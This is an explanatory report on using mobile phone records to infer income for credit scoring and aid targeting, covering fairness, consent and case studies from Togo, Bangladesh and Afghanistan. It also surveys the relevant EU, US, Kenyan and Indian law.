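Checking accuracy group by group may not reveal that a model treats one group worse. Björkegren and Grissen found broadly similar AUCs for women and men, and for people inside and outside the capital, though with wide margins of error. But AUC calculated for each group measures only how well the model ranks people within that group. A model could rank women correctly among themselves and still score all of them too low. A common cut-off would then exclude more women who would have repaid.

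Lenders may never discover such mistakes, because they don't see whether the people they turned down would have repaid. The South American operator could learn more than most lenders because it had deliberately offered credit to customers with good, bad and missing credit histories. A lender that wants to measure its wrongful refusals has to do something similar and accept some losses.

### Phone habits as stand-ins for gender, religion or origin

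Singhal and ElShazly found that firms rarely use gender as an input. A model without that input can still reflect gender, since women and men use their phones somewhat differently. The richest class in the Mexican data was mostly male, so a model trained on that data to recognise rich people could learn to treat calling habits more common among women as a sign of lower income.

Other inputs can stand in for ethnicity or migration. Björkegren and Grissen's features include the country a customer calls, which could identify many immigrants. The customer's most-used tower had the largest weight in two of Doyle and colleagues' models. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, a penalty for using certain towers would fall mainly on some groups. The signal from 24 December could work against people who don't celebrate Christmas, because they have less reason to text all their friends that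 day. Neither study tested for these effects.

A proxy can sometimes favour the disadvantaged group. Singhal and ElShazly analysed data from Eshandi, a lender in Zambia that bases its scores on mobile money. Women scored slightly higher than men and were more likely to receive repeat loans. Vexi, a Mexican card company, also gave women higher average credit limits over time. Both companies supplied their own data, and neither result comes from call records. The results show that whether a proxy helps or hurts a group depends on the data and on what the model predicts. In the same country, a model that predicts wealth may rank women lower than men while one that predicts repayment ranks them higher.

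A lender cannot easily prevent unfair treatment by removing every suspicious input. Cell towers, call times and foreign numbers may all help predict repayment for legitimate reasons, and a model can often infer one from the others. The lender could instead record gender or origin only for testing, and check whether equally reliable borrowers are treated equally. But it may prefer not to hold such sensitive data.

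### Being marked down for knowing poor people

Yolanda, an invented user, earns a good salary but grew up in a poor family. She makes 10 calls to high-earning colleagues and 30 to low-earning relatives. The Beta method gives her a score of 0.16, below the threshold of 0.4, and labels her "low". If she stopped calling her relatives, her score would rise to 0.76 and her label would change to "high", although her salary would be the same.

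Yolanda can control whether she pays her bills on time, but not how much money her family has. If lenders scored people by their relatives' wealth, she would also have a financial reason to avoid her family. Her relatives would be worse off too, since one family member's low score could count against another.

A lender might reply that contacts are informative, like a home address or an employer. In the Mexican data, contacts improved accuracy so much that a lender who ignored them would misjudge many more incomes, including those of some better-off people with poor friends. This is a reasonable argument based on average accuracy, but it gives Yolanda no reason to accept a worse loan because of what her relatives earn.

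The evidence that predictions depend on who a person's contacts are is also weaker for repayment than for income. Björkegren and Grissen left out who a customer's contacts were because they were "hesitant to suggest" that contacts should affect a person's chances of getting a loan. The only contact information they used was the number of contacts and how calls were spread among them, and they still reached an AUC of 0.76 within the same period.

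Even the number of contacts can put some people at a disadvantage. When Doyle and colleagues removed the features counting how many people a customer communicates with, the share of defaulters their model identified fell from 90% to 58%. Someone who has recently moved to a new city, or who talks to friends through an app, may have few contacts in the operator's records but still pay every bill.

### When the guess is right

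Better models would reduce the errors but also make it easier to treat people differently on purpose. Suppose two people each want to borrow $100 for a month and are equally likely to repay. One has a bank account and could borrow elsewhere for a $3 fee. The other has no bank account and would accept a $10 fee. A lender that can tell them apart can charge the second person more for the same risk.

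Charging by income can also help poor people. A phone company that must charge everyone the same price for a data package may choose one that only richer customers can afford. If it can recognise poorer customers, it may offer them a discount and still make a profit. Whether a correct guess about their income helps or harms them depends largely on what other companies they can use. Competition protects a customer who can easily switch companies much better than a borrower whom only one lender will serve.

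A company can also leave people out of an offer. A bank that learned from Luo and colleagues' credit card campaign might text only people in well-connected positions in the network. Everyone else would never know about the offer, so they would have no refusal to complain about. Personalized prices are similarly hard to detect because each customer sees only their own.

### Reaching people with no credit history

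Lenders and scoring firms argue that without a phone-based score, people often could not get a loan at all. In the country that Björkegren and Grissen studied, 34% of adults had a bank account, but 89% of households had a mobile phone. Their sample included 1,025 people with no credit bureau file. The phone model rated some of them at least as safe as the better half of the customers with files, and only 6.6% of that group defaulted. A traditional score could not have identified these people. After the pilot, the operator introduced a similar scoring system.

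Some evidence suggests that new kinds of data lead to more loans. Kakao Bank in South Korea made 1.2 trillion won in additional loans to borrowers with middling or low credit ratings (Jeong, *Kakao Bank extends 1.2 trillion won in additional loans*, 2026), though its credit score doesn't come from call records. In Kenya, 27% of the population had taken out a digital loan by 2018, and more people had loans from digital lenders than from banks or microfinance institutions.

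FinScore can score every applicant, but some will score low and may still be refused a loan. Bankers in South Korea expect more detailed models to exclude some people as well as include others, according to Asia Business Daily's *Is Alternative Credit Evaluation the Key to Identifying Thin Filers?* (2026). Someone who has never missed a loan payment might be turned down for paying phone bills irregularly. Lenders could agree to count only favourable information, but banks would then have less reason to use the scores, because they also want to identify bad risks.

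None of these figures measures over-indebtedness. A borrower who repays by skipping meals or taking out another loan counts as a success in a repayment model. Björkegren and Grissen point out that an operator may be able to freeze a borrower's phone account or take money from their mobile money balance. A low default rate can therefore reflect the lender's power to collect as well as the borrower's ability to pay.

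Failed loans can leave borrowers worse off. The South American operator cancelled the service of customers who defaulted and reported them to the credit bureau. About 10% of the 1,025 people without a credit file defaulted, so roughly 100 of them began their credit history with a default. To find out whether phone-based lending helps borrowers, researchers would have to compare the later debts and living standards of similar people who did and did not get a loan.

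### What happens when people learn the rules

People who know that a phone habit affects their score have a reason to change that habit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them for a particular habit, such as sending texts. In other weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as high earners.

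The researchers assumed that each additional change in behaviour takes more effort than the last. If a rule pays β cents per action, and z extra actions cost a person ½cz² in effort, the person gains most from

z = β / c

where c measures how hard the habit is to change. The estimates of c in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) imply these responses to a payment of one cent per action:

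| Habit | c | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 |

Texts are cheap, calls cost more, and receiving a call requires someone else's help.

People were poor at guessing what a high earner's phone use looks like. Under the rule, making calls raised a person's score and sending texts lowered it. Participants who were told only to act like a high earner made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts. Those who saw the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These changes were all within the margin of error, but they suggest that keeping the rule secret protects a score mainly because people guess the rule wrong.

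*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) found that revealing a standard rule increased its prediction error by 23%, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The paper also presents a rule that gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake, and revealing that rule increased the error by 9.3%. A lender can therefore explain its rule to customers without losing most of the rule's accuracy, at least if the rule is simple. The rules tested used only three habits, and the participants had discussed beforehand how to change their behaviour. A score built from thousands of features would be harder to explain and probably harder to game.

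Gaming the rule doesn't benefit everyone equally. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. People who reported good technical skills found it about 10% easier than others. An applicant who doesn't know the rule, or can't afford the extra calls, may lose a loan to someone who is no more likely to repay.

Lenders can respond by choosing signals that are hard to fake. Björkegren and Grissen suggest spending and travel, which cost money to change. The incomes of a person's contacts would also be hard to fake, so a lender worried about gaming has a reason to give them more weight. That would make it even harder for Yolanda to get a fair score.

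## Aid: finding the poor and missing some of them

The case for estimating income from call records is strongest in aid. In a crisis, a government may have cash to give away but no list of who needs it. Hungry people have to wait while officials build one, but phone companies already hold recent records on much of the population. A "low income" label, which can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, brings money in an aid programme, so the people harmed are the poor whom the model wrongly classifies as better off.

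### How Novissi worked

When lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working in April 2020, the government had no social registry, the database of households and their living conditions that many countries use to allocate benefits. Its 2011 census had not asked about wealth, but a recent voter registry listed each person's home area and occupation. The first phase of the government's cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), used the voter registry to pay about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Women received $22.50 a month and men $20.

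Many of the country's poorest people live in the countryside and were not eligible. For a second phase, with the charity GiveDirectly, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the poorest places. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* describes how researchers helped it choose them:

1. They ranked Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, using a wealth map that another model had produced from satellite images. The 100 poorest became eligible.
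2. In September 2020 they surveyed 8,915 subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons. A phone interview was too short to measure consumption, so they estimated it with a proxy means test based on 12 facts about the household.
3. They trained a model to predict this estimate from phone records, then ran it on every subscriber in the country.

The budget covered 29% of the people who registered. Applicants had to be registered voters in one of the 100 cantons and have a predicted consumption below $1.25 a day, according to the poverty research centre J-PAL. They dialled a code, which worked on the simplest phones, and answered five questions. Those who qualified received mobile money at once. The Star's *Charity uses mobile phone data to identify aid recipients in Togo* (2020) reported that the project had paid 30,000 people by mid-December.

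### What the phone records added

The researchers used the phone survey to compare the model with other methods the government could have used in 2020:

| Method | AUC | Poorest 29% reached | Poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 0.70 | 47% | 53% |
| Farm workers first | 0.61 | 41% | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 0.64 | 39% | 61% |
| Poorest cantons first | 0.59 | 33% | 67% |
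| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 0.57 | 32% | 68% |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 30% | 70% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 0.45 | 22% | 78% |

If the government had enough money to pay 290 of 1,000 phone users in these cantons, choosing them with the phone model would reach 136 of the 290 poorest. Choosing by prefecture, the best geographic method, would reach 113, and a lottery would reach about 87. Using the model would therefore reach 23 more of the poorest than choosing by prefecture, for the same total payments. It would still miss 154 of the poorest, and the government would pay 154 other people instead. Most of those others would probably be poor by international standards too, since 76% of the survey's respondents had an estimated consumption below $1.90 a day.

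These figures use the proxy means test as the ground truth, although it explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. One of the test's main inputs is the prefecture where a person lives. The phone model's data included the prefectures people called from, so part of its measured success may come from recovering that input. The location features alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the test, compared with 0.41 for all the features together.

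For a hypothetical national programme, the researchers could measure poverty by consumption itself, which interviewers had recorded in person in 2018–19. The phone model would have reached 50% of the poorest 29%. An asset index would have reached 54%, a ten-question scorecard 60% and a proxy means test 63%, though the last figure is optimistic because the researchers built and tested the means test on the same survey. Putting farm workers first, which requires no phone records, would have reached 52%.

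Phone records helped most within the poorest cantons, where location and occupation do less to distinguish people. The survey-based methods that did better required information on every household, which Togo did not have. The phone-based model also needed a fresh survey, because out-of-date training data would have removed most of its advantage over geographic targeting.

### Everything else an applicant needed

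The model was only the last of six hurdles:

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Being registered to vote | 83–98% of adults |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Having used the SIM card in recent months | 72–97% of registrations |
| Trying to register | 35–46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Being selected by the model, if among the poorest | 47% |

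Registration took four attempts on average. Multiplying the six shares would exaggerate the losses, because the same people often fail at several steps. For instance, the model identified 61% of the poor people who did register.

About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register and 72% of those succeeded, so about 29% of voters registered. If the poorest registered at that rate and the model identified 61% of those who did, roughly 18 in every 100 of the poorest would have been selected. The true figure could be higher, because people who tried to register were poorer than average, or lower, because some of them had SIM cards with no recent activity to score. Even a perfect model would have left most of the poorest people unpaid, because they never completed the registration.

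### The fairness audit

A model that misses half of the poor could miss them evenly across groups, or miss mostly women or one ethnic group. The researchers checked for this by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. For each group, they compared the share of people a method would pay with the share who were poor. They also subtracted each person's true rank from the predicted rank to see whether a method consistently placed some groups too high or too low.

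The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. It also did not produce significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household, though its accuracy varied slightly between them. No method treated all groups equally, and the geographic methods had the largest differences between groups.

The comparison of shares is a weak test by itself. For a group of N people it equals

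(non-poor people paid − poor people missed) / N

which is zero whenever the two kinds of error are equally common, however many there are. If 30 of a group's 100 members are poor and a model pays 30 members, only 15 of them poor, the group passes the test although half of its poor members get nothing. The comparison of ranks can reveal more, because it shows how far the model misplaces individuals.

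The audit used 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey whose phone numbers matched the operators' records, and looked at the head of each household. It can show that the model treated women and men with phones similarly, but it leaves out women who had no phone.

### People without phones, and phones with several users

In rural Togo, 71% of men but 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. Ownership had probably risen by late 2020, but 23% of the people in the phone survey were women. If applicants had to own a phone, aid targeted by a model equally accurate for both sexes would still reach far fewer women than men.

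Novissi reduced this problem by letting several people register through one phone, each with their own SIM card and voter ID. A woman could put her card into her husband's phone and apply. But a new or rarely used card has no calling history, and 27% of registrations came from cards with no outgoing calls or texts in the preceding months. The researchers suggest that some families registered one member on their main card and other members on spare cards.

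A SIM card shared by several people has plenty of call records, but they describe all of its users. If a farmer lends his phone to a son who trades in town, the model may treat the father as a trader. Survey data can have the same problem. In the 2018–19 survey, the researchers did not know which household member used the number the household gave.

More recent figures from Bangladesh show much wider ownership. GiveDirectly puts the share of families with at least one phone at 98%, but adds that women, disabled people and the very poorest are the least likely to own one. Women without their own phone may not be able to use the family's freely.

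An aid agency also has to decide where to rank households without phones, and the right ranking depends on the country. In Togo, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. In the Bangladeshi study described below, the 4% of households without a phone were no poorer than the rest.

Aiken and colleagues tested both options in Afghanistan, using a programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 poor villages. A community ranking followed by a survey visit had already determined who was ultra-poor. Among 535 households with phone records, the phone model had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for an asset index and 0.71 for consumption. Combining all three gave an AUC of 0.78. Tan and colleagues call the phone model's performance comparable to that of the survey measures, but this holds only for households with phones. When the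 researchers added households without phones and ranked them last, the model did little better than a lottery.

Ranking households without phones first brought the AUC back to 0.68. This is weaker evidence about call records than it seems, because about 16% of households had no phone and the programme had places for only about 5%. Households without phones, ranked in random order, would have filled every place, so call records would not have affected who got aid. People who learned of such a rule would also have a reason to hide their phones.

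### Algorithms, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

An agency can ask neighbours who is poor instead of using a model or a survey. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared all three methods in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. They interviewed 5,006 households about their consumption and obtained phone records from all four operators. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, they invited 12 to 25 residents to rank every household by placing cards along a string. GiveDirectly then used the phone model to choose about 22,000 households for cash transfers.

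| Method | AUC | Poorest 21% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.82 | 52% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 0.75 | 42% |
| Phone model | 0.61 | 32% |
| Community meeting | 0.58 | 26% |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 21% |

The phone model was slightly more accurate than the community meetings, but both were much less accurate than the surveys. GiveDirectly claims in its summary of the project that the phone method "matched survey-based methods", but acknowledges later on the same page that the proxy means test was more accurate. The phone model did worse than in Togo, probably in part because the study covered a small area with less variation in wealth.

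The meetings may also have been better than their score suggests. The organisers asked residents to identify the people with the lowest socio-economic status, then judged the answers by consumption. Residents were more likely to choose widows and widowers than others with similar consumption, perhaps because they knew of hardships that a spending survey doesn't capture.

Accuracy costs money that could otherwise go to the poor. To weigh the two, the researchers gave a household with consumption c a well-being of

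U = c^(1−σ) / (1 − σ), with σ = 3

so an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who lives on $1 a day as to someone who lives on $2. They then calculated how much each method would achieve as a share of what perfect, free information would achieve. In Bangladesh, where interviews cost only $1.25 per household, the proxy means test achieved 58% and the phone model 45%. In Togo, with interviews at $4, the phone model came out slightly ahead, 68% to 66%, because it left $82 for each recipient instead of $78. The Togolese calculation leaves out households without phone records, which favours the phone model.

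The phone model is the better choice when the budget is small relative to the number of households to screen. A survey becomes the better choice at about $15 per household with the Bangladeshi accuracy and a $4 interview, and at $51 with the Togolese accuracy. Of 95 countries, 66 spend more than $51 per household on cash assistance, so a survey would be better for most of them if there is time for one. A phone model takes a few weeks to train, while a household survey can take many months, so speed is a better argument for Novissi's phone model than cost.

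### Who gave permission

The low cost also depends on not asking people for consent first. In their Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues estimated that screening one more household by phone records would cost almost nothing, but noted that collecting consent in person would raise the cost close to that of a proxy means test. Asking for consent by phone would preserve much of the saving.

In Togo, the people surveyed to train the model gave informed consent, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*. The Togo study doesn't mention getting consent from the other subscribers whom the model scored. The operators' records covered 5.8 million active numbers, including those of people in Lomé who could not have received the rural payments. Someone in an eligible canton who objected could refuse to apply and forgo the money,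 but the model would already have scored them.

The government could have added a question to the registration menu asking applicants for permission to use their phone records. About 245,000 subscribers tried to register, so the operators would have needed to supply records for only about 4% as many numbers as they did. But applicants might then have had to wait for a decision, whereas Novissi could pay them immediately because it had scored subscribers in advance.

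The Bangladeshi project asked households for consent. The operators' staff extracted 1,578 summary features for those that agreed, so neither the researchers nor the government saw individual calls. Only 2% of surveyed households refused or gave no number. In their simulations, the researchers ranked these households last, so they would get nothing from a programme that pays 21% of households. If the real programme applied the same rule, households that refused gave up any chance of the transfer. According to the study, the transfer was about $300, enough to cover nearly seven weeks of consumption for a family of five at the poverty cut-off, though GiveDirectly reports only $136. A family that needs the money that badly hardly has a free choice about sharing its data.

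The consent rate in Afghanistan is better evidence of what people will accept. The researchers asked for consent in 2018, after the programme had chosen its recipients, so nobody could lose a place by refusing. Even so, 99% of households with a phone agreed. But they were agreeing to research, and might have felt differently about a system that could turn them down for aid.

A government can also target aid without using any personal records. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, tested satellite-based wealth maps that Nigeria used to choose areas for cash transfers. Selecting whole wards from the maps identified the poor with an AUC of 0.87. The similar map of Togo's cantons had an AUC of only 0.59, but it was used for the harder task of ranking places that were all among the poorest in the country. Because these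 maps rate whole areas, they can't distinguish between poorer and richer neighbours.

### What recipients think

In October 2024 the Bangladeshi researchers asked 1,100 households about the two ways of choosing recipients. Community meetings seemed fair to 79% of them and the phone method to 45%. These figures are hard to compare because the phone-based payments were much larger and had come months earlier, and the researchers had explained almost nothing about how the phone method worked. People also tended to prefer the method through which they had received money. Still, residents may more readily accept a process they can watch, even if it is less accurate.

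Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed 32 people about privacy in three Togolese villages. Most had applied to Novissi, and 15 had received money. The interviewees worried mainly about people close to them. They would feel ashamed if neighbours learned that they were struggling, and someone might envy them and wish them harm if it became known that they were doing well. Several women feared that their husbands would take their money, and some men feared the same of their wives.

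Few minded if the government had the same information. One man explained that officials "can't envy me". A 60-year-old was the exception, saying that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide".

A shared phone may threaten these villagers' privacy more than a government database does. Novissi sent money to the phones of successful applicants and a text message to the others, so anyone who picked up the phone could learn whether the application had succeeded.

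The interviews also raise doubts about how well people can understand what they are consenting to. In early phone interviews, some people assumed that operators record what callers say, so Kahn and colleagues made printed pictures to show what the records contain. Even with the pictures, many people in the next round of interviews could not imagine what anyone would do with the records. The researchers warn that participants often took them for Novissi staff, which may have made people more positive about aid.

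In the last round, the researchers read thirteen participants four invented scenarios about using phone records. All thirteen wanted the government to use the records to find poor people and give them money, and all rejected using the records to force the poor to work or to punish people who didn't practise a religion. Ten pointed out that phone records could be misleading, for example because the money in someone's mobile account may belong to somebody else. When the interviewers asked about other concerns with the helpful uses, participants raised only accuracy. Novissi's model would have correctly identified fewer than half of the poorest people, although each of the government's alternatives would have missed more.

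## What the law says about inferred income

Yolanda, the invented user, has a good salary and poor relatives. Suppose her phone operator combines its call records with a bank's client file, estimates that she has a low income and sells the estimate to a lender, which then refuses her a loan. Her brother Óscar is a client of the bank, and his low income contributed to the estimate. Their legal options depend on where they live and which step they object to.

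### Using the call records

In the European Union, an operator must first comply with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), or ePrivacy Directive, which member states apply through national laws. Under the directive, call records are "traffic data", which the operator must erase or anonymise once it no longer needs them to carry the call. It may keep what it needs for billing, but only until the customer can no longer challenge the bill.

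With prior consent, the operator may also use the records to market communications services or to provide a "value added service", meaning one that needs the data for something beyond transmission and billing. A credit card is not a communications service, so a campaign like Luo and colleagues' would not qualify as marketing one. A credit score that Yolanda had asked for might count as a value added service, but the operator would lack consent if it scored every customer without asking. Replacing her number with a code doesn't help the operator, because a lender can only use a score it can connect to her.

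Óscar may have a right here too. The directive requires consent from the subscriber or user "to whom the data relate", and the record of a call between two people relates to both. Its definition of a user includes people who have no subscription with the operator. Read literally, the directive requires the operator to get Óscar's consent as well as Yolanda's. The operator would probably reply that it can't ask everyone who calls its customers, and the directive contains no rule for resolving this.

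A pending Belgian case resembles Yolanda's, though it concerns a score for trustworthiness, not income. BICS, a Belgian company, connects calls between hundreds of operators. The privacy group noyb alleges in *TeleSign secretly profiles half of the world’s mobile phone users* that BICS passed data such as call duration and regularity to TeleSign, a US company in the same corporate group. TeleSign gave each number a "trust score" from 0 to 300, which clients such as TikTok used to decide whether to let someone sign up. When several users asked their operators who had received their data, none named TeleSign, but TeleSign confirmed that it had scored those users. The Belgian regulator said in February 2025 that it was investigating, according to noyb's case log, *C063 Telesign, BICS, Proximus PLC*.

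### Whether an estimate is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. In the 2017 Nowak case, which concerned an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that such information includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. Yolanda's score relates to her in all three ways. The GDPR's definition of profiling also explicitly includes predicting someone's "economic situation".

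Yolanda can therefore ask for a copy of her Beta score, but correcting it may be harder because 0.16 accurately describes her calls and does not state her salary. If the operator instead recorded "low income" as a fact, she could use a payslip to dispute it.

An outside analytics firm that receives only scrambled codes could argue that it holds no personal data. In September 2025 the CJEU accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The European Commission then proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

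### Why income gets no special protection

The GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, the use of data revealing a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, as well as data about health and sex life and some genetic and biometric data. Income is not on the list, which grew out of a 1981 Council of Europe convention and mostly covers traits for which people have faced persecution or discrimination. Leaving income off is also practical, because employers, banks and tax offices handle it every day, and a general prohibition would need so many exceptions that it might achieve little.

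The argument for adding income is that people also face discrimination for being poor. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "property", although it binds public bodies more directly than private lenders.

Income isn't sensitive data in law, but call records may still qualify for the stronger protection that sensitive data get. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive trait from them, as when a spouse's name reveals sexual orientation. Regular calls to a church or a cancer clinic could meet that test. An operator that estimated income from call records with identifiable numbers might then break the rule on sensitive data.

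### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. Yolanda's operator could argue that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

A lender had turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

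The CJEU held that computing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency would have decided nothing and the lender doesn't know how the agency computed the score. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result.

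The ruling would cover Yolanda's operator if the lender nearly always follows the operator's scores, even with a loan officer's signature on each refusal. But the German court had found that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so an operator whose score was one of ten things a lender considered could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

Óscar has fewer rights under the GDPR, because the lender decided nothing about him:

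| Right | Yolanda | Óscar |
|---|---|---|
| See the data | Her call records and her score | His income and his own call records |
| Object to the use of the data | Yes, if the company relies on its "legitimate interests" and not on consent | Yes, on the same condition |
| Have a person review the decision | Yes, if the score largely determined it | No |

Even a successful objection by Óscar might not help his sister. If he received 10 of her 30 calls to low earners and the bank withdrew his income from the file, her score would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, still far below the threshold of 0.4.

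The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income and expenses. An estimate that puts three in ten people in the wrong half of the population by income hardly meets that standard. The directive also excludes social networks as a source, but this seems to mean social media platforms, so a phone company's record of who calls whom may still be allowed.

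### What the operator has to explain

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low, according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't match the refusal.

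An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of comparable scores. The CJEU required a simpler explanation. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain how it used her data in terms she can understand. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be.

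For Yolanda, such an explanation might be that she made 10 calls to high earners and 30 to low earners, and that she would have been labeled "high" if she had made 31 calls to high earners. She could understand this and see how little it has to do with her salary.

But if Yolanda called only a few people, she could use the explanation to work out what each of them earns. Her right to an explanation then conflicts with Óscar's right to keep his income private. The CJEU requires the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to trade secrets, and national law may not impose a general rule excluding them from disclosure.

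### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties would apply to a phone operator that sells income estimates for lending decisions.

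The AI Act's rules on credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, as Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, the GDPR remains the main protection against a bad score. The AI Act also does little for Óscar, since it gives the right to an explanation only to the person affected by the decision.

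### The United States: permission from the customer

Section 222 of the US Communications Act protects what a carrier learns about a customer by providing the service, including whom the customer calls, how much and from where. Without the customer's approval, the carrier may use this information in identifiable form only to provide the service and for a few other purposes, such as billing and preventing fraud. Computing an income score for a lender is not one of them, so Yolanda's carrier would need her permission, but not Óscar's, to compute the score, even before selling it.

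The law has a gap for text messages. Section 222 protects information about the use of telecommunications services, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 2018 that texting is an information service. A carrier could therefore argue that it is allowed to score customers by their texts.

The FCC has enforced section 222 against carriers whose contracts let intermediaries collect and resell customers' locations. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers paid, then argued in court that the fines violated their constitutional right to a jury trial. One appeals court agreed and cancelled AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the rest.

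The Supreme Court sided with the FCC on 4 June 2026, by eight votes to one, but its reasoning may weaken future fines. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court found the FCC's procedure for issuing fines constitutional because the fines aren't binding. A carrier owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. Until then, the fine accrues no interest and the FCC can't hold it against the carrier in other proceedings. A carrier fined for selling income scores might therefore refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, although a public trial could damage its reputation.

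The law protects Óscar's income information most strongly from being shared by his bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 generally requires banks to notify customers and let them opt out before sharing their financial information with unaffiliated companies, but if Óscar doesn't opt out, his bank may share his income.

### US rules on credit reports and equal treatment

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers and sell it for lending decisions. An operator selling income scores would probably be covered. The lender would have to tell Yolanda that a report had contributed to the refusal and name the company that supplied it. She could then ask for her file and dispute errors in it.

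The operator might rely on an exemption for reports that cover only a company's own dealings with a customer. That defence is plausible if the score is based on Yolanda's calls and bills, but weak if it also uses bank data on other people's incomes.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Low income is not on the list. Lenders must also give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, so a lender that bought Yolanda's score would have to find out what had lowered it.

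The official commentary on the act's regulation extends the protected traits to people with whom an applicant associates, so a lender may not reject someone for dealing with members of a particular religion. A lender may still reject Yolanda because her relatives are poor, unless their poverty is a proxy for a protected trait such as national origin. Even then, she might have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. Courts and regulators long allowed claims based on unequal effects alone, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed ending such claims under this act.

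### Kenya and India

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR and gives people a similar right against purely automated decisions. But its list of sensitive data, unlike the GDPR's, includes "property details" and details about a person's family. A model that predicts an asset index might therefore need a stronger legal justification in Kenya than in Europe. An estimate of monthly income fits the term "property details" less well.

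Kenya's regulator has also acted for people who were not borrowers. In 2023 it fined the digital lender Mulla Pride nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000) for getting people's names and numbers from third parties and sending them threatening messages. The penalty shows that someone in Óscar's position can win a complaint. However, the people in that case knew the lender had their details because it contacted them, while Óscar would have no such sign that a model had used his income.

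India's central bank has barred lending apps from reading borrowers' call logs and contact lists since 2022, and it kept the ban when it reissued its digital lending rules in 2025. The ban applies even if the borrower consents. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, to sign up a customer and check their identity.

This protects Óscar better than a consent rule would, because Yolanda can't give away information about their calls. But it applies to the lender's app, and does not clearly stop a phone operator from computing a score on its own computers and selling it to the lender.

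### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of these rules cover how a company gets data or what it must disclose afterwards. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that people have too little control over the conclusions drawn from that data. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because, in practice, people have weaker rights to see, correct and contest them than they have over data they supply themselves.

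Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

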